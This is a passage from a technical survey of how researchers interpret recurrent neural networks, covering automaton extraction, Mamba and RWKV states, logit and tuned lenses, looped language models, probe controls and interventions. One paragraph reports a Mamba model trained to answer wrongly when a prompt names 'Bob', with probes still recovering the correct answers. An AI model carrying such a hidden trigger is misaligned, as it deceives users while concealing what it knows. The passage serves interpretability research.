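In some systems, nearby states move apart exponentially. One of Kolen's examples is a rule that doubles a number and keeps only the fractional part. If the output is A below 0.5 and B above it, starting values of 0.200 and 0.201 give the same outputs for eight steps and different outputs at the ninth. Using smaller regions delays the split but does not prevent it. Kolen also built a network with three units and no input, and started it from 1,000 states within 0.01 of a common centre. After seven steps the states lay on both sides of the output boundary, and after fifty they had spread over the whole attractor. A machine extracted from such a network would have several possible next states for the same region, so the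 network would appear random even though its update is deterministic.

His other example is a point that moves round a circle at constant speed. An observer who records whether the point is on the left or the right gets runs of r followed by runs of l, whose lengths differ by at most one. The sequences for all speeds together form a context-free language, and a machine needs a stack for counting to recognise it. If the observer divides the circle into three parts, the same motion produces a context-sensitive language, which a machine with one stack can't recognise. The apparent complexity therefore depends on how many regions the observer chose.

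Several papers address the concern that the observer invents the regions. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that a network performing a finite-state computation must organise its hidden states to mimic the smallest automaton for it, so the regions in such a network are its own. Das and Mozer, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, cluster the hidden states during training so that discrete states form in the network itself, but this does not help with a network that is already trained. The method of Weiss and colleagues bases every state of the final automaton on strings that the network classifies differently, so a bad division of the space can't add states.

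Kolen himself accepted extraction as a way to design an automaton, after which the engineer can discard the network. The review *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* has a similarly practical goal of producing a more transparent model that mimics the network well enough. Measuring the model's fidelity to the network is enough for that goal, whether or not the regions exist in any deeper sense.

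The objection still applies without chaos, as in sentiment networks that add up evidence along a line attractor. Suppose a region covers logits from 0 to 1 and "good" adds 0.3. The word moves a state at 0.8 into the next region but leaves a state at 0.2 in the same one, so the same word can cause two different transitions from one region. Strictly, no two points on the line are equivalent, because some continuation would lead to different predictions from each. For example, a continuation that lowers the logit by 0.5 leaves a review at 0.8 positive but makes one at 0.2 negative. Any finite graph of such a network is therefore an approximation, and the researcher chooses the number of regions.

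### Networks that imitate hidden Markov models

A network with continuous states can nevertheless develop discrete regions by itself. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025) trained ungated networks to reproduce the output of hidden Markov models. Such a model has a few unobserved states, switches between them at random and emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the current state. The simplest model had two states and a 5% chance of switching at each step. One state emitted the first of three symbols with 99% probability, and the other emitted the third with the same probability. The networks received only random numbers as input.

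One might expect a fixed point for each state of the Markov model. Without input, however, every network settled at a single fixed point. With random input, the hidden state circulated on closed orbits and lingered in slow clusters, each with its own distribution over the symbols. Torre and colleagues measured how many steps pass on average before the leading symbol changes, and used this residency time to divide the space:

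| Zone | Residency time | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster | more than 8 steps | the state lingers, and small displacements shrink |
| Kick-zone | 2 to 8 steps | a few unstable directions push the state away from the cluster |
| Transition | fewer than 2 steps | the state moves directly to the next cluster |

They restarted a network 30 times from the same hidden state to check that the zones differ in more than speed. The random inputs were the same, partly new or entirely new. From a transition zone, the trajectories stayed close together under all three conditions. From a cluster, they spread out as more of the noise changed, and some crossed the kick-zone while others returned. Random input therefore determines when the network leaves a cluster but has little effect on its route after that.

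The researchers traced the switch to two groups of three units, one for each direction of travel. Silencing these units kept the state in its cluster, and doubling their activity made it overshoot the next one. Intervening on control units did not disrupt the switching.

This is better evidence for discrete regions than a clustering score, because the zones respond differently to the same change in input. However, the researchers chose the cut-offs of 2 and 8 steps. The match with the Markov model may also be less close than it appears. A Markov model is equally likely to leave a state however long it has been there, whereas the networks switched at fairly regular intervals. Three of the four measures of success are based on counts of single symbols or pairs of successive symbols, so they could miss this difference.

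The regions also did not correspond one-to-one to the states of the Markov model. When the researchers arranged three, four or five states in a chain, with output probabilities that changed gradually along it, the networks formed no additional slow clusters. Instead, they represented the intermediate states through the angle between the orbit and the readout vectors. If a researcher set a clustering method to find five regions because the data came from five states, it would return five even though the network had fewer than five slow clusters.

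## Maps of recurrent language models

The text classifiers in the earlier sections have between two and sixteen classes, but a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary. Huginn, the model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025), has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. A map with one colour per token would be unreadable, and many of its borders would only separate near-synonyms such as "good" and "great".

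In a classifier with few classes, most directions in the hidden state have no effect on the current output. In Huginn, nearly every direction in the final state can change some token's probability, because the state has only 5,280 numbers, far fewer than there are tokens in the vocabulary. Changing only the state's length does not affect the probabilities, because the model rescales the state before the readout.

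### Reducing the vocabulary

To get a readable map, a researcher can colour each state by the relative probability of a few candidate answers, by the entropy of the whole distribution, or by the probability of one token. Suppose a model with only five tokens has read "the movie was" in three different contexts:

| State | "good" | "bad" | "great" | "a" | "not" | Share of "good" against "bad" | Entropy |
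|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 1.56 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

With "good" and "bad" as the candidates, all three states get the same colour, even though the model is almost certain to write "great" at B and "not" at C. Entropy and the probability of "good" both separate A from the other two states, but not B from C. Counting "great" as a favourable candidate raises the favourable share at B to 0.99, but the share at C is still 0.86 because "not" isn't on the list. The candidates' total probability, which is 0.40 at A and 0.04 at B and C, is a useful warning that a map can show as brightness.

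In *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, Luo and Yu (2026) divide changes in candidate scores into a part common to all candidates and a part that changes the differences between them. From A to B, the log-probabilities of "good" and "bad" both fall by 2.3, so the difference between them stays at 1.1. The common part also depends on how unevenly the candidates share their total probability. If, starting from A, "good" rises to 0.39 and "bad" falls to 0.01, the total is still 0.40, but the average log-probability drops by 1.0.

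Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, score an answer of several tokens by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This score depends on the states at several positions, so no single point on the map represents it.

### States in Mamba and RWKV

Most language models are transformers, which store vectors for every earlier token and look them up with an operation called attention. Researchers developed most interpretability methods on transformers. One of the open questions listed in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, is how recurrent models store and update information in their states.

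Mamba and RWKV are families of language models that are recurrent over tokens. Each model is a stack of layers, and every layer carries its own state from token to token. The layers also add their outputs to the residual stream, a vector that passes up through the stack at each token. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) gives the update of a Mamba layer as

h_t = Ā_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t, y_t = C_tᵀ h_t

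where Ā_t = exp(Δ_t A) and B̄_t = Δ_t B_t. Here x_t comes from the layer below, and the layer calculates Δ_t, B_t and C_t from x_t. A large Δ_t nearly erases the old state, and a small one preserves it. If A is −1, a Δ_t of 0.1 keeps 90% of the old state and a Δ_t of 3 keeps 5%. The memory time for a constant Δ_t is 1 / (Δ_t |A|), or 10 tokens and a third of a token in these cases. A researcher can therefore calculate the memory time within one layer without searching for fixed points, although Δ_t changes with every token.

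In other models the state of a layer is a matrix, or several matrices. RWKV changed from vectors to matrices between its fourth and fifth versions. *On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) gives the simplest form of such a state:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ, o_t = S_t q_t

The layer stores a value v_t under a key k_t and retrieves it with a query q_t. Suppose it stores (2, 1) under the key (1, 0), then (0, 3) under the key (0, 1). The state is now

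S = [2 0; 1 3]

with a semicolon between the rows. The query (1, 0) returns (2, 1), and the query (0, 1) returns (0, 3). If the second key had been (0.6, 0.8), the query (1, 0) would have returned (2, 2.8), because overlapping keys mix their values. RWKV-7 reduces this problem. According to *SANE* (2026), its update lets old entries decay and removes some of what the matrix holds under a chosen key before adding the new value.

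A researcher can flatten a matrix state into a vector and project it like any other state, but the map is harder to interpret. The output depends on the query as well as the state, so a point on the map has an expected prediction only for a given current token. The layer's output then passes through nonlinear layers that also use their own states. So even with the token and all other states fixed, the decision regions in one layer's state space can have curved borders and be split into separate pieces.

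The number of tokens read so far also affects the map. *State Rank Dynamics in Linear Attention LLMs* (2026) proves that, for two common designs, the rank of the matrix after t tokens is at most t. So after three tokens, the matrix can return only combinations of three vectors, whatever the query. This limit alone may cause states from early in a text to group together.

Raw states can also look almost identical. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average cosine similarity of 0.9999 between states of a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. A probe trained on these states learned only to predict the most common class. The information it needed could still lie in the states' small deviations from their shared direction. Training a probe after subtracting the average state and rescaling the remainder would test this.

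A suitable transformation can make a state readable. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines Mamba models trained to store and recall pairs of tokens. Converting the models' states into tables with one row and one column per vocabulary token revealed the stored pairs, although the states themselves showed no clear pattern.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and readout to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. If layer ℓ changes the stream from h_ℓ to h_ℓ + F_ℓ(h_ℓ), the lens ignores the additions from layer ℓ onwards:

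LogitLens(h_ℓ) = LayerNorm(h_ℓ) W_U

W_U contains the readout vectors of all the tokens. The same readout gives an exact expected prediction for the last hidden state of a review classifier, but most language models never use it on a middle layer. The tuned lens therefore first applies a trained translator, a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts the translator until the result is close to the model's own final distribution.

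Suppose the readout vectors are (1, 0) for "good" and (0, 1) for "bad", and a middle layer holds (0.2, 0.9). The remaining layers add (0.7, −0.7), so the final state is (0.9, 0.2) and the model predicts "good". Without normalisation, the logit lens gives "bad" at the middle layer. If the remaining layers always swap the two numbers, a tuned lens can learn the swap and give "good". But its translator is a probe, so it can also use correlations that the later layers don't use.

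Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tried both lenses on three Mamba models and a three-billion-parameter RWKV-4 model in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024). The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and its perplexity fell steadily with depth, as in transformers. In early layers, the logit lens did much worse on Mamba than on RWKV. Mamba uses the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score output tokens, so in those layers the logit lens mostly returned the token the model had just read.

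They also trained a Mamba model to answer questions wrongly when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and correctly when it contained "Alice". Probes trained only on "Alice" prompts could still recover the correct answers from the residual stream on "Bob" prompts. A map coloured by the model's output would not show this information.

The two lenses and the probes read the residual stream, not the state that the model carries to the next token. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, read that state with a Jacobian lens. For 1,000 texts, they calculated how a small change in each number of the state would affect the residual stream after the last layer, at the current token and later ones. The average of these effects is a matrix that converts a state into a form the readout can use. The lens is therefore a linear approximation of the real, nonlinear readout,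 and it works only to the extent that the effects are similar across texts.

One test measured whether the lens could find concepts that a model needs on the way to an answer, with a score from 0 to 1 for how highly it ranked the right token. On Mamba-2, the state scored higher than the residual stream on all six kinds of task. In the task about the order of arithmetic operations, for example, the state scored 0.795 and the residual stream 0.460. On poetry, the state scored only 0.101, about 0.05 above a control with shuffled coordinates. On questions that require two facts, a combined reading scored 0.679, compared with 0.557 for the state and 0.475 for the residual stream.

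In some prompts, earlier content stayed readable in Mamba's state while becoming more or less readable in the residual stream. Sawatzky and colleagues had suggested a similar division for LSTMs, in which the cell state carries information the output does not yet use. The evidence for Mamba is stronger, because this lens is computed from the model's own derivatives and its scores are reported with a shuffled control.

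### Repeating layers before each token

Mamba and RWKV update their states once per token. Huginn is recurrent over depth instead, which means that it repeats the same four layers many times before it produces one token. Its opening layers, the prelude, turn the text into vectors e. The repeated core then updates a state s, which starts as random numbers:

s_i = R(e, s_{i−1})

The index i counts repetitions, not tokens. After the last repetition, the final layers, called the coda, turn s into token probabilities. Information from earlier tokens arrives through attention, as in other transformers.

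A trajectory of s therefore shows how the model arrives at a single prediction. The model reads no new words along the way, and the input e stays constant. Constant input, a convenient assumption for a review classifier, is Huginn's normal condition, so fixed points describe how the model ordinarily operates.

Geiping and colleagues applied PCA to the states of all tokens in a prompt and drew the paths of selected tokens along the first six components. Many paths went straight to a fixed point. The token "3" in a maths problem about a "3 egg omelette" instead settled into an orbit visible in all three pairs of components. The token "wrong" in another prompt drifted in one direction. Paths from different random starting states showed the same patterns.

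Geiping and colleagues suggest that orbits could help with arithmetic and that drifts could count repetitions. Their plots cannot confirm either role because they show a few examples in six of 5,280 dimensions and colour the paths by repetition, not by prediction. According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), such motion may support the computation, or it may be a slowly fading remnant that only delays settling.

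Blayney and colleagues measured how common these paths are. They ran Huginn for 128 repetitions on the test questions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and compared each token's states with its final state. About 0.02% of tokens did not reach a fixed point. With the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their orbit plots, the share was 0.14%, and 2.8% of the questions contained at least one such token. With padding of the same length, the share was 0.05%, so the prompt's length does not explain the whole difference.

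These numbers are low partly because the criterion for a fixed point is loose. It requires only that at least 90% of the states have a cosine similarity of 0.95 or more with the last state. That allows an angle of up to about 18 degrees, so a small orbit counts as a fixed point. Blayney and colleagues set the thresholds by eye and advise caution about the exact percentages, but orbits and drifts were also rare with other settings.

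A converged model can still trace a loop on a map. Blayney and colleagues show that when a repeated block reaches a fixed point, each layer inside it also reaches its own. Suppose the first of a block's two layers halves a number and adds 2, and the second halves the result. The state settles at 2.67 after the first layer and 1.33 after the second, so a map that plots every layer shows it alternating between these values. Plotting only the state at the end of each repetition removes this loop and leaves any real orbit visible.

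### Settled states and settled predictions

*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) treats a fixed point as a sign that the model has finished reasoning. At an exact fixed point the prediction can no longer change, because the closing layers always give the same output for the same state. But experiments use looser criteria than an exact fixed point, and a prediction can also become final long before the state stops changing.

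In *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) compared eight models that repeat layers. They called a token's state settled if its last steps were less than a quarter as long as its first. They also recorded the first repetition after which the most likely token never changed.

| Model | Prompt enters | Tokens with a settled state | Generated tokens decided at the first repetition |
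|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | at every repetition | 98–100% | 33% |
| Parcae, Rec-OLMo | at every repetition | 98–100% | 76–89% |
| LoopUS | once | 98–100% | 33% |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion parameters | once | 93–96% | 76–89% |
| Ouro, 1.4 billion parameters | once | 10–19% | 76–89% |

The smaller Ouro model usually reaches its final prediction immediately, although its state seldom settles. Huginn's state nearly always settles, but its prediction often changes before then. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73–88% of the change in the output distribution came after the model had reached its final prediction, when the state was mostly moving further into a decision region it had already entered.

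Studies also define "settled" differently. Blayney and colleagues found that the smaller Ouro model kept drifting over 128 repetitions. Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for only six repetitions, and under their criterion a state would count as settled even if its steps shrank to a fifth of their initial length and then stayed that long. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) requires a step shorter than 2% of the state's length, but fifty such steps in one direction could still move the state by nearly its own length.

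### Can intermediate states be read as reasoning steps?

If Huginn solves 2 × 3 + 1 in stages, the intermediate result 6 might become readable before the answer 7. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, looked for this order with the logit lens and the coda lens. The coda lens runs an intermediate state through Huginn's closing layers before the readout.

The two methods often gave different results for the same state. After the last of the four repeated layers, the logit lens returned unrelated words such as "friendships", while the coda lens returned digits. After the first layer, the logit lens returned mostly digits and the coda lens returned general words such as "answer". This fits the later finding that each layer approaches its own fixed point, because a lens that works for one fixed point may not work for another.

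Lu and colleagues then followed the ranks of the intermediate result and the final answer through 16 repetitions, using the layer that worked best with each lens. They chose 67 problems that the model answered correctly and in which both results were single digits. Both results rose in the early repetitions, with the final answer ahead from the start, but around the sixth repetition the intermediate result moved ahead in most examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that the model might be re-evaluating its answer using the intermediate result, but they left a closer look to future work. They found little evidence of separate reasoning steps but did not rule them out. The averages could hide steps that occur at different repetitions in different problems.

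The choice of lens matters even more over longer distances. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) found that a lens aimed at Ouro's final output showed only punctuation in the first three of its four loops, while lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed meaningful content from the second loop onwards. In Huginn, a lens worked over only about two repetitions, although the model carried content through all sixteen. Failing to find an intermediate answer with one lens is therefore weak evidence that the state doesn't contain one.

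### Which findings carry over from small classifiers

Researchers have retested the fixed-point result most directly, though the method for finding the points and the purpose they serve differ. Blayney and colleagues ran the models until their hidden states stopped changing, which finds only attracting points. The minimisation used on small networks also finds saddles. A sentiment network needs a line of slow points to retain information about a review, whereas a model that starts each token from random numbers has to discard those numbers. Blayney and colleagues measured a largest eigenvalue of 0.48 for the linear part of the update in a version of Llama converted to repeat its layers. The linear part alone gives a memory time of 1.4 repetitions, compared with about 1,000 words in the Yelp LSTM.

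Olszowiec and colleagues also tested whether later outputs are better, using prompts in which the next token was known. Over 16 repetitions on maths problems, Huginn's accuracy rose from 0.454 to 0.620. The smaller Ouro model was trained to use four repetitions, and two more lowered its accuracy from 0.605 to 0.580 and made its probabilities less well calibrated. Across the models, an earlier repetition had the right token for 3–11% of prompt tokens where the last one did not. Later updates can therefore make a correct answer wrong, as they can in classifiers that produce an output at every step.

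These retests examine recurrence over depth, whereas the original findings were about memory from one word to the next. Nobody appears to have checked whether the states of a large Mamba or RWKV model form a line for two opinions or a triangle for three topics. A first test could follow reviews with increasing amounts of neutral text, then prompt the model for a verdict and record the log-odds of "positive" against "negative". If the log-odds stay at many different levels, the model has a graded memory like that of the small networks. If they collapse to two levels, it has stored only the verdict.

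## Testing whether a map explains a decision

Suppose a map of hidden states shows two groups of points, one for positive reviews and one for negative ones. The groups may be only an artifact of the projection, or the network may classify a review by moving its state into one of them. The table lists four claims, from weakest to strongest, with a test for each.

| Claim | Test | Example that passes this test but fails the next |
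|---|---|---|
| The sampled states form groups on the map | Redraw the map with other settings, random starts and texts | t-SNE keeps drawing one review as a separate string, although other reviews pass through the same part of the full space |
| The states form groups in the full space | Compare distances or neighbours in all dimensions | In the small example network, the states after "great" and "awful" lie far apart, but both decay to (0, 0) |
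| The network's update keeps the states in their groups | Start from these states and run the network on empty or neutral input | One unit stores the first word of the text, but neither the readout nor any other unit uses it |
| The grouping causes the output | Move a state from one group to the other, continue the text and compare the outputs | – |

In the example network, adding ten empty steps after "great" lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.86 to 0.44, and adding them after "awful" raises it from 0.04 to 0.35, so the readout gives both reviews the same class.

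A short-lived group can also influence the output. In the Yelp GRU described earlier, the displacement caused by "not" fades within a few words, yet removing it at every step disrupts negation. Testing whether moving states changes the output is therefore worthwhile even when the states don't stay in place.

In their study of sentiment networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues drew a hypothesis from a PCA map. The states seemed to move along a line on the map, so the researchers tested whether the network's update produces the line attractor described earlier. They also refitted the curve of slow points in the full space, using a method based on each point's neighbours, and the points' positions along the curve matched those on the PCA map. They did not test whether moving a state along the curve changes the final classification.

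### Controls for a group of states

The easiest control is to redraw the map with a different perplexity or random start. If a group disappears, it came from the settings. Even if it remains, t-SNE's distortions may have created it, so the other controls use the full hidden-state space.

Testing on held-out sequences shows whether a pattern extends beyond the texts in which the researcher found it. The researcher fits the clusters, thresholds or probes on some reviews and evaluates them on others. All the states from one review have to go into the same set. If the researcher splits the states individually, the state after word 80 may end up in the test set while its near copies after words 79 and 81 are in the training set.

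The way labels are shuffled also affects the test. Suppose nine of each state's ten nearest neighbours come from its own review, and half the reviews are positive. Shuffling the labels state by state lowers the agreement between neighbours to about 0.50, but shuffling them review by review leaves it at about 0.95, because neighbours from the same review still share a label. An observed agreement of 0.95 is therefore no evidence that the states are organised by sentiment, even though it is well above 0.50.

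Mapping an untrained network as a control shows how much of a pattern comes from the architecture and the input. This control matters most when the map is coloured by expected prediction, because even a linear readout with random weights divides the space with a flat border, and its logit changes smoothly across it. A clean border between two colours is therefore no evidence that training organised the states.

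Untrained networks can resemble trained ones in other ways. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues gave the same inputs to trained and untrained ungated networks and measured how well a linear transformation could align their states (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, 2019). Some trained networks matched untrained ones better than they matched trained networks with a different activation function (the nonlinear function that each unit applies). A high similarity score between two trained networks is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to scores for untrained networks.

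Claims about alignment need a comparison with random directions. In the sentiment study, Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared the direction of the slowest mode with the direction of the curve, and did the same for random vectors of the same dimension. The cosine between two random directions has an average size of about 0.08 in a space with 100 units and 0.64 on a plane, so a cosine of 0.5 would be far above chance in the larger space but not on a plane.

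### Control tasks for probes

A probe can reach high accuracy by learning the task itself from its training examples, with little help from the way the network organises its states. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to recover parts of speech from ELMo, a set of word representations produced by a large bidirectional LSTM. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, which it kept wherever it occurred. Grammar is no help in predicting these tags, so the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The selectivity of the probe is

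selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on real tags, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can memorise nearly everything, so its accuracy is the weakest evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way to limit such probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

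Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes the word's identity easier to recover, which helps with both tasks. The same may happen on a hidden-state map, because the state just after a word often reveals which word it was.

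The control task works only because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. Giving each film review a random label would not work, because no probe could predict the labels of unseen reviews better than chance.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the method because the control task differs from the real one in more than randomness. For example, "love" can be a noun or a verb in real English but always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a case in which the control gave a misleading result. Its prompting method reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones, and so appeared to be the least selective probe, although other experiments in the paper indicated the opposite. As an explanation, the paper considers that the representations themselves may contain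 the information the control task requires. Because representations include word identity, a good score on random tags does not have to come from the probe alone.

Control tasks are still in use, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents selectivity as a standard baseline. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) uses both shuffled labels and random directions as controls, and measures each result against the spread of its own control. The spread matters because a probe score of 0.70 is ten standard deviations above a control average of 0.50 if the control's standard deviation is 0.02, but only 1.3 if it is 0.15.

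*Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) describes a bidirectional LSTM that predicts the suffixes of Basque words and seems not to use all the information a probe can find in its states. Probes could often recover the grammatical information needed for the right suffix even when the network predicted a wrong one. This suggests that some errors arise after the network has stored the information. But the probes had hidden layers of 100 and 50 units, and without a control task it is hard to know how much of their success came from their own training rather than from information in the LSTM's states.

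### What recurs in other networks

A finding may pass every control and still hold for only one training run. In the universality study, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained 2,880 networks for each of three tasks from neuroscience. They combined four architectures, two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of penalty on the weights, and trained each combination from 30 random starts.

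In one task, the network had to store the last signal, +1 or −1, on each of three inputs. There are eight possible combinations, and a typical network had eight stable fixed points, arranged like the corners of a cube, with saddles between them. To turn this structure into a graph, the researchers started the network 100 times near each fixed point and recorded which fixed point it reached.

The graphs were very similar in all four architectures, but the geometry of the states differed. It was more similar among networks with the same architecture or activation function. Distances and angles on a map may therefore reflect the choice of architecture, while the number of stable points and the routes between them more likely reflect the task.

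This result is partly a product of the method. To compare the graphs, the researchers excluded networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number. The excluded networks made up less than 10% of the total, but they were the most likely to contradict a claim of universality.

The agreement was also less complete in a task where the network had to add up one of two noisy inputs and ignore the other. All architectures formed approximate line attractors, but the arrangement of the slow points varied with the activation function. The ungated networks stored the sum in a single slow mode, while the gated networks spread it over several.

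Other studies found more variety in the solutions networks reach. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) reports that on several tasks, networks with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of classes. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, networks with the same task and loss also developed several internal structures, although one group of units kept much of its independence from run to run.

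Standard training may also hide some of the variety in solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each new network if its states can be predicted linearly from those of the earlier ones. On every task it tested, this produced networks that stored information in directions that changed over time, rather than in fixed points or slow curves. Some performed better than ordinary networks under difficult new conditions. A task that requires remembering evidence therefore does not by itself force a network to have a line attractor.

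*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) explains such differences with a minimal task, in which a linear network receives a number and must return it after a delay. If the weights have to be small, the best solution is a single persistent mode aligned with the readout vector, much like a line attractor. Gradient descent from small starting weights also finds this solution. If the activity has to be small, a better solution is a chain that passes the number through many directions and amplifies it just before the network must return it.

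A chain of three units shows why this matters for maps. The number z enters the third unit as 0.04z, moves to the second unit as 0.2z at the next step, and then reaches the first unit as z, where it is read out. Over these three steps, the first unit has 96% of the variance and the third only 0.15%. But adding 0.1 to the third unit at the start changes the output by 2.5, while adding 0.1 to the first unit at the start has no effect, because that amount leaves the chain before the output is read. A PCA map would discard the only direction through which a researcher could change the answer at the start. In the networks that Qian and Pehlevan optimised for low activity, the directions with the most variance also differed from those with the most influence on the output.

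### Changing a state

An intervention measures this influence directly. The researcher stops the network after word t and moves the hidden state by a distance a along a direction u of length 1:

h̃_t = h_t + a u

The network then reads the remaining words as usual. The effect is the final logit with the change minus the final logit without it. The researcher repeats this for many texts, and for random directions with the same a.

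The immediate effect on the logit follows from the readout alone:

ỹ_t − y_t = a w·u

If u points along the readout vector w, the logit immediately rises by a|w|, the largest immediate effect that a change of that size can have. In a network with 100 units, a random change of the same size has, on average, about a twelfth of that effect. This is true of any network with a linear readout, trained or not. Showing that a change along w affects the present prediction, even much more than a random change does, is therefore no evidence about how the network works.

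The effect after the remaining words depends on the updates. For a small push, it is approximately

ỹ_T − y_T ≈ a w · (J_T … J_{t+1} u)

where each J is the Jacobian J_rec of one update, calculated at the state that the network has reached. The next table shows two pushes of size 0.3 in the four-word review, both applied just after "movie".

| Direction of the push | Change in logit at once | After "was" | After "great" |
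|---|---|---|---|
| Along the readout vector | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| At right angles to the readout vector | 0.00 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

About a ninth of the first push remains in the final logit. The second push has no immediate effect but changes the logit after the next word, because the update moves part of the second unit's value into the first. Someone who looked only at the current output would overestimate the first push and miss the second.

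Random directions can be too weak a control. If the states of real texts vary mostly in three of 100 dimensions, a random push will lie almost entirely in the other 97, where the network may damp it. Random directions within the three main dimensions are a stricter control. Another is the difference between two states from real texts, which is also less likely to push the network into a state that no real text produces.

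### Correcting errors in verb agreement

Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, intervened on a trained LSTM language model with two layers of 650 units. They tested whether the model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one in sentences such as "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests". The test has 41 original sentences, each with at least three words between subject and verb, and nine nonsense variants of each, made by replacing its words with random ones of the same grammatical type.

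They first trained probes to predict from the LSTM's states whether the main verb should be singular or plural. On the upper layer's hidden state, the probes were right 90% of the time in sentences where the model later chose the correct verb, and 62% of the time where it chose the wrong one. The probes' accuracy already differed between these two groups of sentences when the LSTM read the subject.

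When a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb, the probes' accuracy on the wrongly processed sentences fell below chance after that noun. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that the states no longer contained the information. But a probe that does worse than chance on a two-way choice is still detecting something in the states, perhaps the intervening noun's number.

The intervention stopped the LSTM just after the subject, applied the probes to the hidden state and cell state of both layers, and moved each vector slightly in the direction that brought the probe's answer closer to the correct grammatical number. The LSTM then read the rest of the sentence without further changes.

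| Test sentences | Accuracy without the change | Accuracy with the change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.1% | 85.4% |
| Nonsense variants | 70.7% | 75.6% |

For the 41 original sentences, these percentages correspond to 35 correct answers instead of 32. The 369 variants provide stronger evidence, with 279 correct instead of 261.

The result concerns the model's choice of verb, several words after the change. Probes at the following words also became more accurate, even on the gates, which the researchers had not altered directly. In the sentence about the official estimate, the model scored "suggest" slightly higher than "suggests" before the change and clearly lower after it, while its scores for the words in between hardly changed. This is good evidence that the LSTM uses the directions the probes found.

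The study did not report results for a random change of equal size. That would be a weak control, because the researchers chose the sign of each change according to the correct answer. A fairer control would take one random direction, add it for plural subjects and subtract it for singular ones. If accuracy stayed at 78.1% and 70.7% under this control, the gain would depend on the directions the probes found. The method also can't repair errors in ordinary use, because it needs to know in advance whether the subject is singular or plural.

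### Information that linear directions miss

Researchers who use probes and interventions often assume that each piece of information has its own direction in the hidden-state space. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small GRUs for which this assumption fails. The networks read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. Even the smallest, with 48 units, repeated 95% of the sequences perfectly.

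The researchers first looked for a separate linear subspace, a set of directions, for each position in the sequence. They ran the network on two sequences, then replaced the part of the first run's final state that lay in one subspace with the same part from the second run. If that subspace stored the symbol at position 3, the network should then repeat the first sequence with its third symbol replaced by the third symbol of the second sequence. They also tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols.

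Neither version worked on the smallest networks. Csordás and colleagues noticed that the update gates in these networks closed gradually as the sequence went on, and suspected that the networks stored the position of a symbol as a magnitude. Suppose A is the vector (1, 0), B is (0, 1), and the three positions have the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B, A is then

(1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (1, 0) = (1.01, 0.1)

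The largest component shows that the first symbol is A. Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the next symbol is B, and subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves the last A. The researchers call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time. Both As lie on the same axis, so no direction represents only one position.

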